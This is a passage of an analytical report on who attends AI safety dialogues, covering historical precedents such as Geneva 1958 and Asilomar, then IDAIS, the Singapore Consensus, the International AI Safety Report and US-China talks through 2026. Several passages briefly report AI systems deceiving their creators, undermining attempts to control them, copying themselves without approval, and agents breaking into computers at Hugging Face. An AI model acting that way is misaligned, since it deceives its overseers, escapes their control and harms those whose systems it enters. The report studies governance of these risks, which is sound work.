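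The experts were well qualified but had little data. They had earthquake records and measurements from chemical explosions, but only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, had produced useful seismic records. They had to use this one small explosion to estimate the seismic signals of larger explosions in other places.

The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and their signals were weaker than the experts had expected from the Rainier test. American scientists concluded that the first movement would often be too faint to read. The proposed network could achieve the performance the experts had promised at 5 kilotons only at roughly 20, and below that level many more earthquakes would be hard to tell from explosions. Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND then calculated that a country could muffle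 an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. When the United States presented the new results in January 1959, Soviet negotiators suspected that it was trying to back out of an agreed report. Experts from the two sides met again late that year but could not agree on how to interpret the data.

The disagreement was one reason why the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Soviet and American governments also disagreed about how many inspections to allow. More seismologists would not have solved the problem in the summer of 1958, because the measurements they needed did not exist. Somebody with political experience on the Western side might have helped by insisting that the report present its 5-kiloton figure as provisional and explain how new data would change it. The experts' figures also made the number of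 unexplained tremors that a treaty can tolerate look like a scientific question, although it is a political judgement.

A later body, the Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring, avoided some of these problems by continuing to meet for about twenty years. The disarmament conference in Geneva accepted Sweden's proposal for the group in 1976, and governments from the West, the Soviet bloc and the non-aligned countries nominated its members. They were told to design a system for exchanging seismic data, but not to judge whether it would be good enough to enforce a treaty. This restriction left the most contentious question to diplomats and probably helped the scientists keep working when relations between the superpowers were bad.

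The members could also test what they had designed. In a worldwide exercise in 1984, participating countries mainly exchanged short summaries of their stations' measurements. In a second exercise in 1991, they exchanged much more of the recorded ground motion, which let analysts elsewhere check an interpretation. A third began in 1995 and became the prototype for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The experts who met in 1958 had proposed a network after seven weeks of talks but never had the chance to run it.

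The group had no power to bring about a treaty, and for most of its existence the nuclear powers did not want one. When they started negotiating in 1994, the group's members had a tested method ready and knew each other well. The negotiations produced a treaty in 1996, which has still not entered into force. The group's readiness suggests that a standing technical group can be worth having even when no agreement is in sight, though it may also prepare for a negotiation that never comes.

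### Asilomar

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 was much less about rivalry between states. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying the new combinations could escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. Berg and four other scientists then invited about 140 people to Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Most were molecular biologists, though a few lawyers also took part. Participants came from more than a dozen countries, including the Soviet Union. The organisers also admitted more than a dozen journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

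The conference proposed matching precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with special air systems. Participants added biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also asked researchers not to do some experiments for the time being, such as those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

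Some of the agreement can be traced to who attended. Biological containment came from people who knew how to disable a bacterium, including Sydney Brenner, who promoted the idea at the meeting. Lawyers warned the scientists that they and their universities could be liable if somebody fell ill, and several accounts say this made a reluctant audience more willing to accept rules. Biologists meeting alone might have reached the same agreement, but they would not have heard that warning.

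The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, had already set up an advisory committee that could take up the Asilomar recommendations, and it met as soon as the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that kept the principle of matching containment to risk and were stricter than the conference's recommendations on some points. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant. Compliance was voluntary for private companies that took no federal money.

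Critics objected that the organisers of Asilomar had limited the agenda to accidents, excluding biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The narrower agenda helped participants agree within four days. It also meant that nobody had to consider how the new methods might help someone cause harm deliberately, even though the Soviet Union was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme. Security specialists at the meeting might have added deliberate misuse to the list of risks, although they would have been unlikely to discover the Soviet programme.

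Others, including Senator Edward Kennedy, complained that scientists had made public policy in private. Few people at Asilomar could speak for laboratory workers or for those who lived near the laboratories. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review the safety rules. The panel let the work go ahead with additional precautions. Residents might have objected whoever had attended Asilomar, but the scientists' agreement clearly did not settle the matter for them.

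### How far the analogies reach

These cases are famous, so they may not be representative. Meetings that achieved nothing leave fewer records and attract fewer historians, so a search for precedents will tend to find meetings that produced results. There is also no comparison group, since nobody held a second Geneva conference in 1958 with a senior Western diplomat, or a second Asilomar with security experts. An explanation based on who attended can fit the record well and still be wrong, because the meetings also differed in other ways. The seismologists of the 1980s, for example, had better instruments, more data and more time together than those of 1958.

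The technologies also differ, and Fujimoto and Benz accept that no historical analogy fully captures AI. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, they point out that nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large facilities and that they developed over decades. AI is digital and may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. The Group of Scientific Experts could spend years refining its methods because an underground explosion shook the ground in much the same way in 1995 as in 1976. A test for a dangerous ability in an AI model, however, may need revision when the next model comes out.

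Differences in ownership are probably the main limit on comparing these meetings with AI dialogues. The American government owned the results of its Nevada tests and could show them to Soviet scientists. The NIH could enforce Asilomar's ideas because universities depended on its grants. No single research funder has similar power over the companies that build frontier AI. An organiser who copied the Pugwash or Asilomar guest list of professors and government advisers would leave those companies out.

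## Who attends the scientist-led AI safety dialogues

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), AI's counterpart to Pugwash, well-known computer scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and sign a joint statement. The published lists of signatories show how heavily the meetings rely on professors and policy figures, and how many people from AI companies take part. A scientific exchange in Singapore, a programme of the World Internet Conference in China, and the International AI Safety Report also publish names. A person can appear on one list for attending, on another for commenting on a draft, and on a third because a government nominated them.

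### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award in computer science, started the series with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organises the series. It started as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a history on FAR.AI's website.

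IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. The table below counts each person once per meeting, under the first job IDAIS lists for them. The scientists work at universities or research institutes and include one doctoral student. The policy group includes governance scholars, current and former officials, people from standards bodies and civil society, and one philosopher. IDAIS lists no job for four people, so the table groups them by their public careers. The last two columns count people by the country where their employer is based, and both exclude staff of the Safe AI Forum.

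| Meeting | Signatories | Scientists | Company staff | Policy, law and civil society | AI safety non-profits | Based in China | Based in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 15 | 8 |

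The number of scientists has hardly changed, but their share of the signatures fell from 68% in Oxford to 38% in Shanghai. Nearly all the growth in signatories came from people working in policy and at non-profits. These signatories include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS still describes the meetings as gatherings of scientists, which is a fair description of who leads them.

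Only seven people signed as employees or heads of companies, and six of them work in China: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, Zhu Yibo of StepFun, Tian Tian of RealAI and the investor Edward Tian. The seventh is Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The count depends on how people with more than one role are classified. Tang and Bowman, the only company staff to sign in Venice, are also professors, and counting advisory posts would add Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who advises xAI and Scale AI. Either way, the meetings have had little direct access to what Western developers know about their own unreleased models.

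The balance between countries depends partly on where the meeting is held. About half of the signatories in Beijing and Shanghai came from Chinese institutions, compared with a third in Venice and a fifth in Oxford. The country columns are approximate because IDAIS lists each person with the same job at every meeting. For example, it lists Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance, at Johns Hopkins University throughout, although its own account of the Beijing meeting gives her affiliation as the University of Toronto.

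Many of the same people return. The four statements carry 106 signatures from 58 people, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement. Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum signed all four. This continuity may help them pool what they know, as familiarity did in the hidden-profile experiments. It also means that counting signatures overstates how many people the series represents.

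The signatories differ from the attendees. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent participant in Shanghai, but he didn't sign the statement. Zhang Ya-Qin convened in Venice with the other founders, but he is also missing from the list of signatories, perhaps by mistake. Bengio signed the Shanghai statement, but the account of the meeting doesn't mention him among those present, so it is unclear whether he attended.

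The lists omit a larger group, the officials and executives to whom the scientists presented their proposals. IDAIS does not name them. The scientists met senior Chinese officials and company chief executives after the technical discussions in Beijing, and held similar meetings in Shanghai. These meetings let the scientists reach people with power, and according to IDAIS the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. But the officials and executives heard the statement after the scientists had written it, so their knowledge of how a ministry or company works could not affect the text. In Venice, policymakers also joined on the second day, after the discussions on which the scientists based their statement.

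### From general warnings to cyberattacks and pathogens

The Oxford statement, as reproduced by CHAI, warned in broad terms that people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing systems and that future systems might escape human control. The Beijing statement set "red lines", things that no AI system should do. One of them, quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Others concerned deceiving the system's creators, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out cyberattacks.

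The next two meetings dealt with how to tell when a system is about to cross a red line. The Venice meeting covered early-warning thresholds and verification. The resulting statement, reproduced by Gardels, proposed requiring developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing red lines. It also proposed incident reporting and contingency plans, and called for research into ways of checking the safety claims of companies and states. The Shanghai meeting had a narrower subject. The signatories pointed to evidence that some systems already deceive people and undermine attempts to control them. They asked for safety tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and red lines that outsiders can verify.

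The Venice statement had three times as many policy signatories as the Oxford statement, and it called for new institutions. The mix of guests may have led to that emphasis, or the organisers may have planned to discuss institutions and invited people accordingly. The signatory lists do not show which happened.

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, moved furthest from computer science. Its statement, printed in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories predicted that within a year terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities. They wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to the most capable models to fix vulnerabilities before a wider release. They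 also wanted governments and developers to jointly set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delay, and a legal compact to make those thresholds binding.

For biology, the London signatories treated models with published weights separately, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. They proposed removing dangerous material from these models' training data, and conceded that this would only slow the spread of the knowledge. They also wanted tiered oversight, like the safety levels of biological laboratories, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. To judge these proposals, a group needs to know which data are dangerous and which orders a supplier should refuse.

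It is unclear how many people with that knowledge helped write the statement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) credits it to scientists and governance experts but in its text names only the four founders among them, so the table above leaves London out. The detail of the biological section suggests specialist help, though the drafters could have found much of that detail in published research.

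The two language versions also differ. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference doesn't affect any of the recommendations, but a similar slip in a statement about test thresholds could matter a great deal. A bilingual participant with time to compare the texts would catch such slips.

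### The Singapore exchange

Singapore's government convenes a larger and more varied group. Its International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety first met in April 2025, and the participant list published by the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2025) has 111 entries. They include Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems at OpenAI, and Adam Kalai, a research scientist there. The list also includes Lu Chaochao, who leads work on safe AI at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Agnes Delaborde, who heads a French department for evaluating AI and cybersecurity. Singapore thus brought OpenAI's safety staff and a Chinese laboratory's safety lead to the same event, which IDAIS had not done, judging by its signatories.

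A second exchange in May 2026 led to a new edition of the Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). They count more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee, writers, secretariat and other contributors total about 120 people, with each person counted once. By first affiliation, 41 come from non-profits and think tanks, 34 from universities and research institutes, 20 from governments and international bodies, and 20 from companies or an industry body, while five are hard to classify. About 30 belong to Singaporean institutions, about 30 to American ones and just over 20 to Chinese ones.

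The companies on the list include most of the leading developers. Anthropic has two people, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei have one each. This is the widest spread of American and Chinese developers on any of the lists considered here. It may have helped that Singapore, the host, is on good terms with both countries. The subject may also have helped, because agreeing on research priorities commits a company to very little. However, the list gives employers but not job titles, so readers can't tell an engineer who has tested an unreleased model from a policy manager who hasn't.

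Half of the 20 people in the government group work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which also supplied much of the secretariat. Fewer work for government evaluators: two are from South Korea's AI safety institute, one each from the British and Japanese institutes, and none from the American evaluator, CAISI. One person works for the European Union's AI Office, which enforces rules on general-purpose models.

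Comparing the two years would be misleading because the 2025 list records participants in an event and the 2026 list records contributors to a report. A person can attend without contributing or send comments without attending, so a larger group on the second list does not mean that more of its members came. OpenAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory appear on both lists, which shows that their involvement continued.

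Participants' influence on the research agenda is easiest to see among the companies. The 2026 exchange produced a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which act on their own rather than only answering questions. The report drew on developers' accounts of their own practices. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that let people trace what it did, and making sure someone can interrupt it. Academics could have proposed these principles, but they would have known less about which ones companies already follow and where the tools fall short.

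The main report changed too. Its 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. After a year of growing misuse, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, society's resilience when prevention fails, to the Singapore agenda. They also covered child safety and users' mental health, which are outside the main concerns of the IDAIS statements. This breadth is consistent with a contributor list that includes so many officials and non-profits, though the report doesn't attribute priorities to individual contributors.

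Ten of the 14 members of the Singapore Consensus steering committee came from universities or research institutes, and only one, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, came from industry. Eight members, including all four IDAIS founders, had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Because of this overlap, agreement between the Singapore Consensus and IDAIS on a priority is weaker evidence of worldwide scientific agreement than agreement between two separate groups would be.

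### Lists based on membership and nomination

The AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has a different membership, drawn mostly from Chinese organisations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists 61 experts and contributors to the programme and two leaders, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Of these 63 people, 47 belong to organisations in mainland China and four to universities in Hong Kong. Most of the other 12 come from Europe, and the rest from Brazil, Russia, Sri Lanka and elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, appears to be the only American organisation.

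Companies account for 23 of the 63, a larger share than in Singapore. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax build general-purpose models, but most of the other firms are in telecommunications, electronics or media. An organiser can therefore learn a good deal from the programme about how Chinese industry uses AI, but it includes no one from an American developer who could offer a comparison.

The programme's report also calls for a global system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which in practice means American policy. American participants might have objected to that passage or refused to sign the report, so the list is a poor guide to what a balanced Chinese-American meeting would agree on. It is more useful for finding Chinese company staff and security experts who already take part in international work on AI safety.

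Governments chose the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, so an organiser's personal contacts mattered less. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of more than 30 drafts the chapters and outside specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, as well as to senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. Panel members give only technical feedback and the writers decide what to do with it, so government nominees have no veto.

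A British government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, lists the panel's members as of July 2025. The panel had 33 seats, for 30 countries and three international organisations, and two were empty. About 20 of the 31 members held posts in governments or international organisations, six worked at universities or research institutes, two worked at companies, and three are hard to classify. One of these three is the South Korean member, whose listed job title is evidently a copying error. It repeats the Nigerian member's title word for word, including the minister he is said to advise.

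The July list also included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. The report published in February 2026 named 32 countries and organisations that had nominated panel members. The United States was the only one of the earlier 33 not named, but the report introduces the names with "including", so the omission does not prove that it withdrew.

The report credits 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from mainland China. The Chinese participants were the scientists Zeng Yi, who sat on the panel, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who were senior advisers. Zeng also leads the World Internet Conference programme and signed three of the IDAIS statements. People like him are valuable to organisers because they can carry ideas from one forum to another, but including them again broadens participation less than including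 someone new.

### Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists

Biological misuse and cyberattacks are now central to both the London statement and the Singapore agenda, but the lists include very few people from organisations that specialise in either subject. In the table below, a person counts as a specialist if their listed employer or job title refers to biosecurity or cybersecurity. Two employees of the Chinese firm DBAPPSecurity count as both company staff and cybersecurity specialists.

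| List | People | Company staff | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, first four statements | 58 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | about 120 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| World Internet Conference programme, 2025 | 63 | 23 | 0 | 7 |
| International AI Safety Report panel, July 2025 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All seven cybersecurity specialists are in the World Internet Conference programme. Two come from DBAPPSecurity, two from the Cyber Security Association of China, two from Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team and one from the Cloud Security Alliance. At least one more, Delaborde, took part in the 2025 Singapore exchange.

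A group that lists specialists as members hasn't necessarily used their expertise. The World Internet Conference report supports its warning about malicious AI and cyberattacks by citing 11,079 incidents that the European Union's cybersecurity agency recorded in a year. That figure covers attacks in general and gives little indication of how many involved AI. A security expert could have explained the difference, but the list doesn't show who read which passage.

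The zeros in the table are minimum figures, because an employer's name often doesn't indicate a person's field. Dawn Song of Berkeley and Ed Felten of Princeton, both IDAIS signatories, are well known for computer security research, but IDAIS lists them only as professors. The writing team of the International AI Safety Report includes Nicole Wheeler and Richard Moulange, who work on biosecurity, and Vasilios Mavroudis, who works on cybersecurity, but their listed employers are a research funding agency, a think tank and a national institute for data science. Classifying people by employer can also overcount specialists, since someone at a security firm may work in public relations.

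Biosecurity experts also hold their own specialist meetings, so their absence here does not mean that they ignore AI. But it does make it harder for AI scientists drafting a biological threshold to ask them whether the threshold makes sense. The Singapore Consensus prioritizes studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that it is hard to train back in, and screening of DNA orders. AI scientists can lead the work on removing knowledge, but they need biosecurity experts for the other two.

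The Singapore list gives only employers, so a few such experts could be hidden among its 120 or so contributors. A whole profession is less likely to be hidden there, given that one non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, has seven names on the list.

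## Who attends the security-focused and government dialogues

Former officials, retired officers and diplomats hold their own talks on AI, and they publish fewer names than the scientists do. Well-known signatories help the scientists' public statements, but publicity is of little use to a retired general who wants to talk frankly with Chinese counterparts. Governments usually name only the heads of their delegations. The evidence on attendance therefore comes mostly from interviews and news reports, plus one full list of delegates.

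### Unofficial talks on AI and security

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began their Track 2 dialogue in about 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written in early 2024, calls the participants "national security technology experts", which could mean engineers who build military systems or former officials who follow technology. The participants who have spoken in public are mostly policy specialists. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman both worked at the White House, and Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre. The teams may also include engineers, but no full list is known.

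The teams meet in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries of a glossary: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published, so each team could see what the other side's officials mean by them, and did not try to agree on shared ones. The definitions can differ greatly. In 2018, for example, China told a United Nations meeting that one basic feature of a lethal autonomous weapon is that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few weapons would meet that definition, so a Chinese promise to ban autonomous weapons might cover much less than an American reader would assume.

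Comparing such definitions requires people who know military doctrine and law, but not people who have trained or tested frontier models. None of the six terms is specific to those models.

The teams also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle in Lima in November 2024. The dialogue may have helped bring this about, but the United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, and the fact that the dialogue came before the Lima meeting does not show that it persuaded China.

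Another Track 2 group met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* identifies one participant, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. It also quotes an anonymous former senior US official. The article names no organiser or Chinese participant.

This group began discussing AI in about 2018, and according to the former official, the Chinese participants at first wanted to agree on broad principles. The group then worked through a fictional incident in which one country's weapon hit another's plane and killed the pilot because an algorithm had failed. The players realised that the second country would never believe it was an accident unless the first could show that it had done safety work beforehand. They moved on to standards for testing military AI, including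 how a country should investigate an accident and keep the weapon out of service until the fault is fixed.

Military experience was clearly useful for the group's earlier subject. Its next subject was generative AI and chemical and biological weapons, and retired generals know less about the risks there. DefenseScoop does not report whether the organisers planned to invite biologists.

The group had good access to government, at least on the American side. Its members met Pentagon officials before they left for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that without Track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit between Biden and Xi. The article includes no outside confirmation of this, and participants tend to think well of their own work.

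### Do foreign-policy and military professionals dominate?

The limited public information about the Brookings-Tsinghua and Thailand meetings is consistent with Xu and Sun's 2024 claim, written for the Center for Data Innovation, that most participants come from foreign policy and the military. But former officials are also the people most likely to give interviews, so they may be overrepresented among the known names. Sun is a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that co-runs the Brookings dialogue, so he may have seen lists that outsiders have not.

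The best available list of participants comes from a dialogue on a wider subject, the digital economy. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of these talks in Beijing. Their joint statement, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025), lists 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates. The table below groups them by their listed jobs, except for Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation. He is listed as a visiting professor, but the table counts him under security because he is a retired admiral and a former director of national intelligence.

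| Field | Chinese delegates | American delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Business, finance, consulting and industry associations | 6 | 5 |
| Technical and AI research | 4 | 0 |
| Law, trade, governance and other academic work | 5 | 0 |
| Foreign policy and security | 1 | 3 |

Four of the 24 delegates come from foreign policy and security, far from a majority. The scientist-led dialogues don't fit the claim either, since most signatories of the first IDAIS statement were scientists. However, the Beijing delegates met a year after Xu and Sun wrote, and their agenda included semiconductors and 6G. The claim is therefore plausible for dialogues on military AI but wrong if it covers every unofficial dialogue in which AI comes up.

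Xu and Sun's other complaint, that few content experts and industry representatives take part, is better supported. Business people made up almost half of the Beijing delegations, but nobody on the list worked for a frontier AI developer or a government evaluator. All four technical researchers were Chinese, so they had no direct American counterparts.

The delegates seem to have recognised that they lacked technical expertise. They recommended official talks on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods", meaning tests whose results the two countries can compare even if their standards differ. They also wanted leading AI laboratories and safety experts to hold a separate dialogue on loss of control, and they asked governments to put more technical experts on their delegations. As trade and policy specialists, they could recognise that these subjects matter, but they could hardly have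 worked through them in four days.

### Geneva, 2024

Diplomats and White House staff attended the official US-China talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Neither government put its arms-control officials in charge. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator took part in supporting roles.

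The meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on the sale of AI chips. The two governments later agreed to a second round but never held it.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026) argues that the channel ended primarily because generalists from the diplomatic service and the NSC ran it. Their institutions could not test frontier models and had no authority over them. The argument makes sense as an account of how talks become permanent. An agency that tests models every week has staff, a budget and continuing questions for its counterpart, so its contacts can survive an election. When a White House adviser and a temporary envoy leave office, nobody below them has a reason to stay in contact with Beijing.

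Hass, however, blames poor diplomatic preparation. Geopolitechs argues that the agendas were mismatched partly because Beijing treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted to discuss specific risks. Adding engineers would not have settled that disagreement about purpose.

Mistrust could also explain the outcome. Chips and AI were already central to the rivalry. In a 2026 interview quoted by Geopolitechs, Trump said it was hard to call for guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Asia Society accepts that mistrust is fundamental but thinks it cannot explain why cooperation fails even when leaders want it.

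The change of administration can explain only part of why the dialogue had no second round. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his government showed little interest in the dialogue and concentrated on controlling chip exports, according to Geopolitechs. But the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to hold a second round.

Later events also count against Asia Society's ranking of the causes. The two governments revived the talks in 2026 under a treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade, although according to Asia Society neither country had closed the gap in its institutions. Political interest was enough to restart the dialogue. The lack of technical capacity may better explain why the Geneva talks produced so little that a new administration saw no loss in dropping them.

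### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). On 19 May, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. The White House had not made a formal announcement.

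The next known meeting was part of a day of trade talks in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due in Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the meeting in advance as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the delegations, and the trade negotiators Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang attended. They met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*.

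It is unclear how much of that time went to AI. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Greer said American export controls were not on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Leaving them out may have helped the two sides avoid repeating their argument in Geneva. A working group was to continue the next day. Technical staff could have taken part, but the published accounts do not name its members.

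After the Washington summit on 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence", The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Three days later, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported Beijing's approval of the dialogue.

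Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which had organised the digital economy dialogue in Beijing a year earlier. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Beijing delegates had also recommended talks on testing and may have influenced him, but by then many others were recommending the same thing.

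Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio seated beside Trump. The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person taking part. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

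Without a text, outsiders cannot tell what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved enough. Trump and Xi do not seem to have discussed such questions. When asked what minimal safeguards for AI would mean, Trump answered that they had not gone into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have spent years comparing definitions.

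No full attendance list has been found for New York, Washington or Shenzhen, and no report found so far names a technical specialist from either government at the AI talks. Such specialists may well have attended without publicity. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was the only technology executive known to have attended the May and September summits. His attendance does not mean that he joined the discussions on AI risk, and a chip supplier is not a substitute for someone who tests models.

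It is also unclear whether the new dialogue has held a first session. The Board of Trade, which the two leaders agreed in May to set up, first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By late November, no similar announcement about the AI dialogue had turned up. Heads of government can start such a process quickly, but comparing test methods requires longer meetings between other people.

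### The incident channel

The United States proposed the incident channel in New York, and Bessent said it would cover national security incidents. He did not make clear in his November speech whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each of the two governments would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it could learn of them and warn the other. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other. They would also need technical staff for this work, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

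The threshold for a call between the two governments is hard to settle. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in that damages nothing would require a call under Triolo's test but might not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks the two leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

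A warning also reveals something about the sender's systems and their weaknesses to a rival, so Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. Asia Society notes that Chinese operations against American infrastructure make cybersecurity a delicate subject, and suggests that technical experts may find it easier to discuss biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

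### The expertise-authority gap

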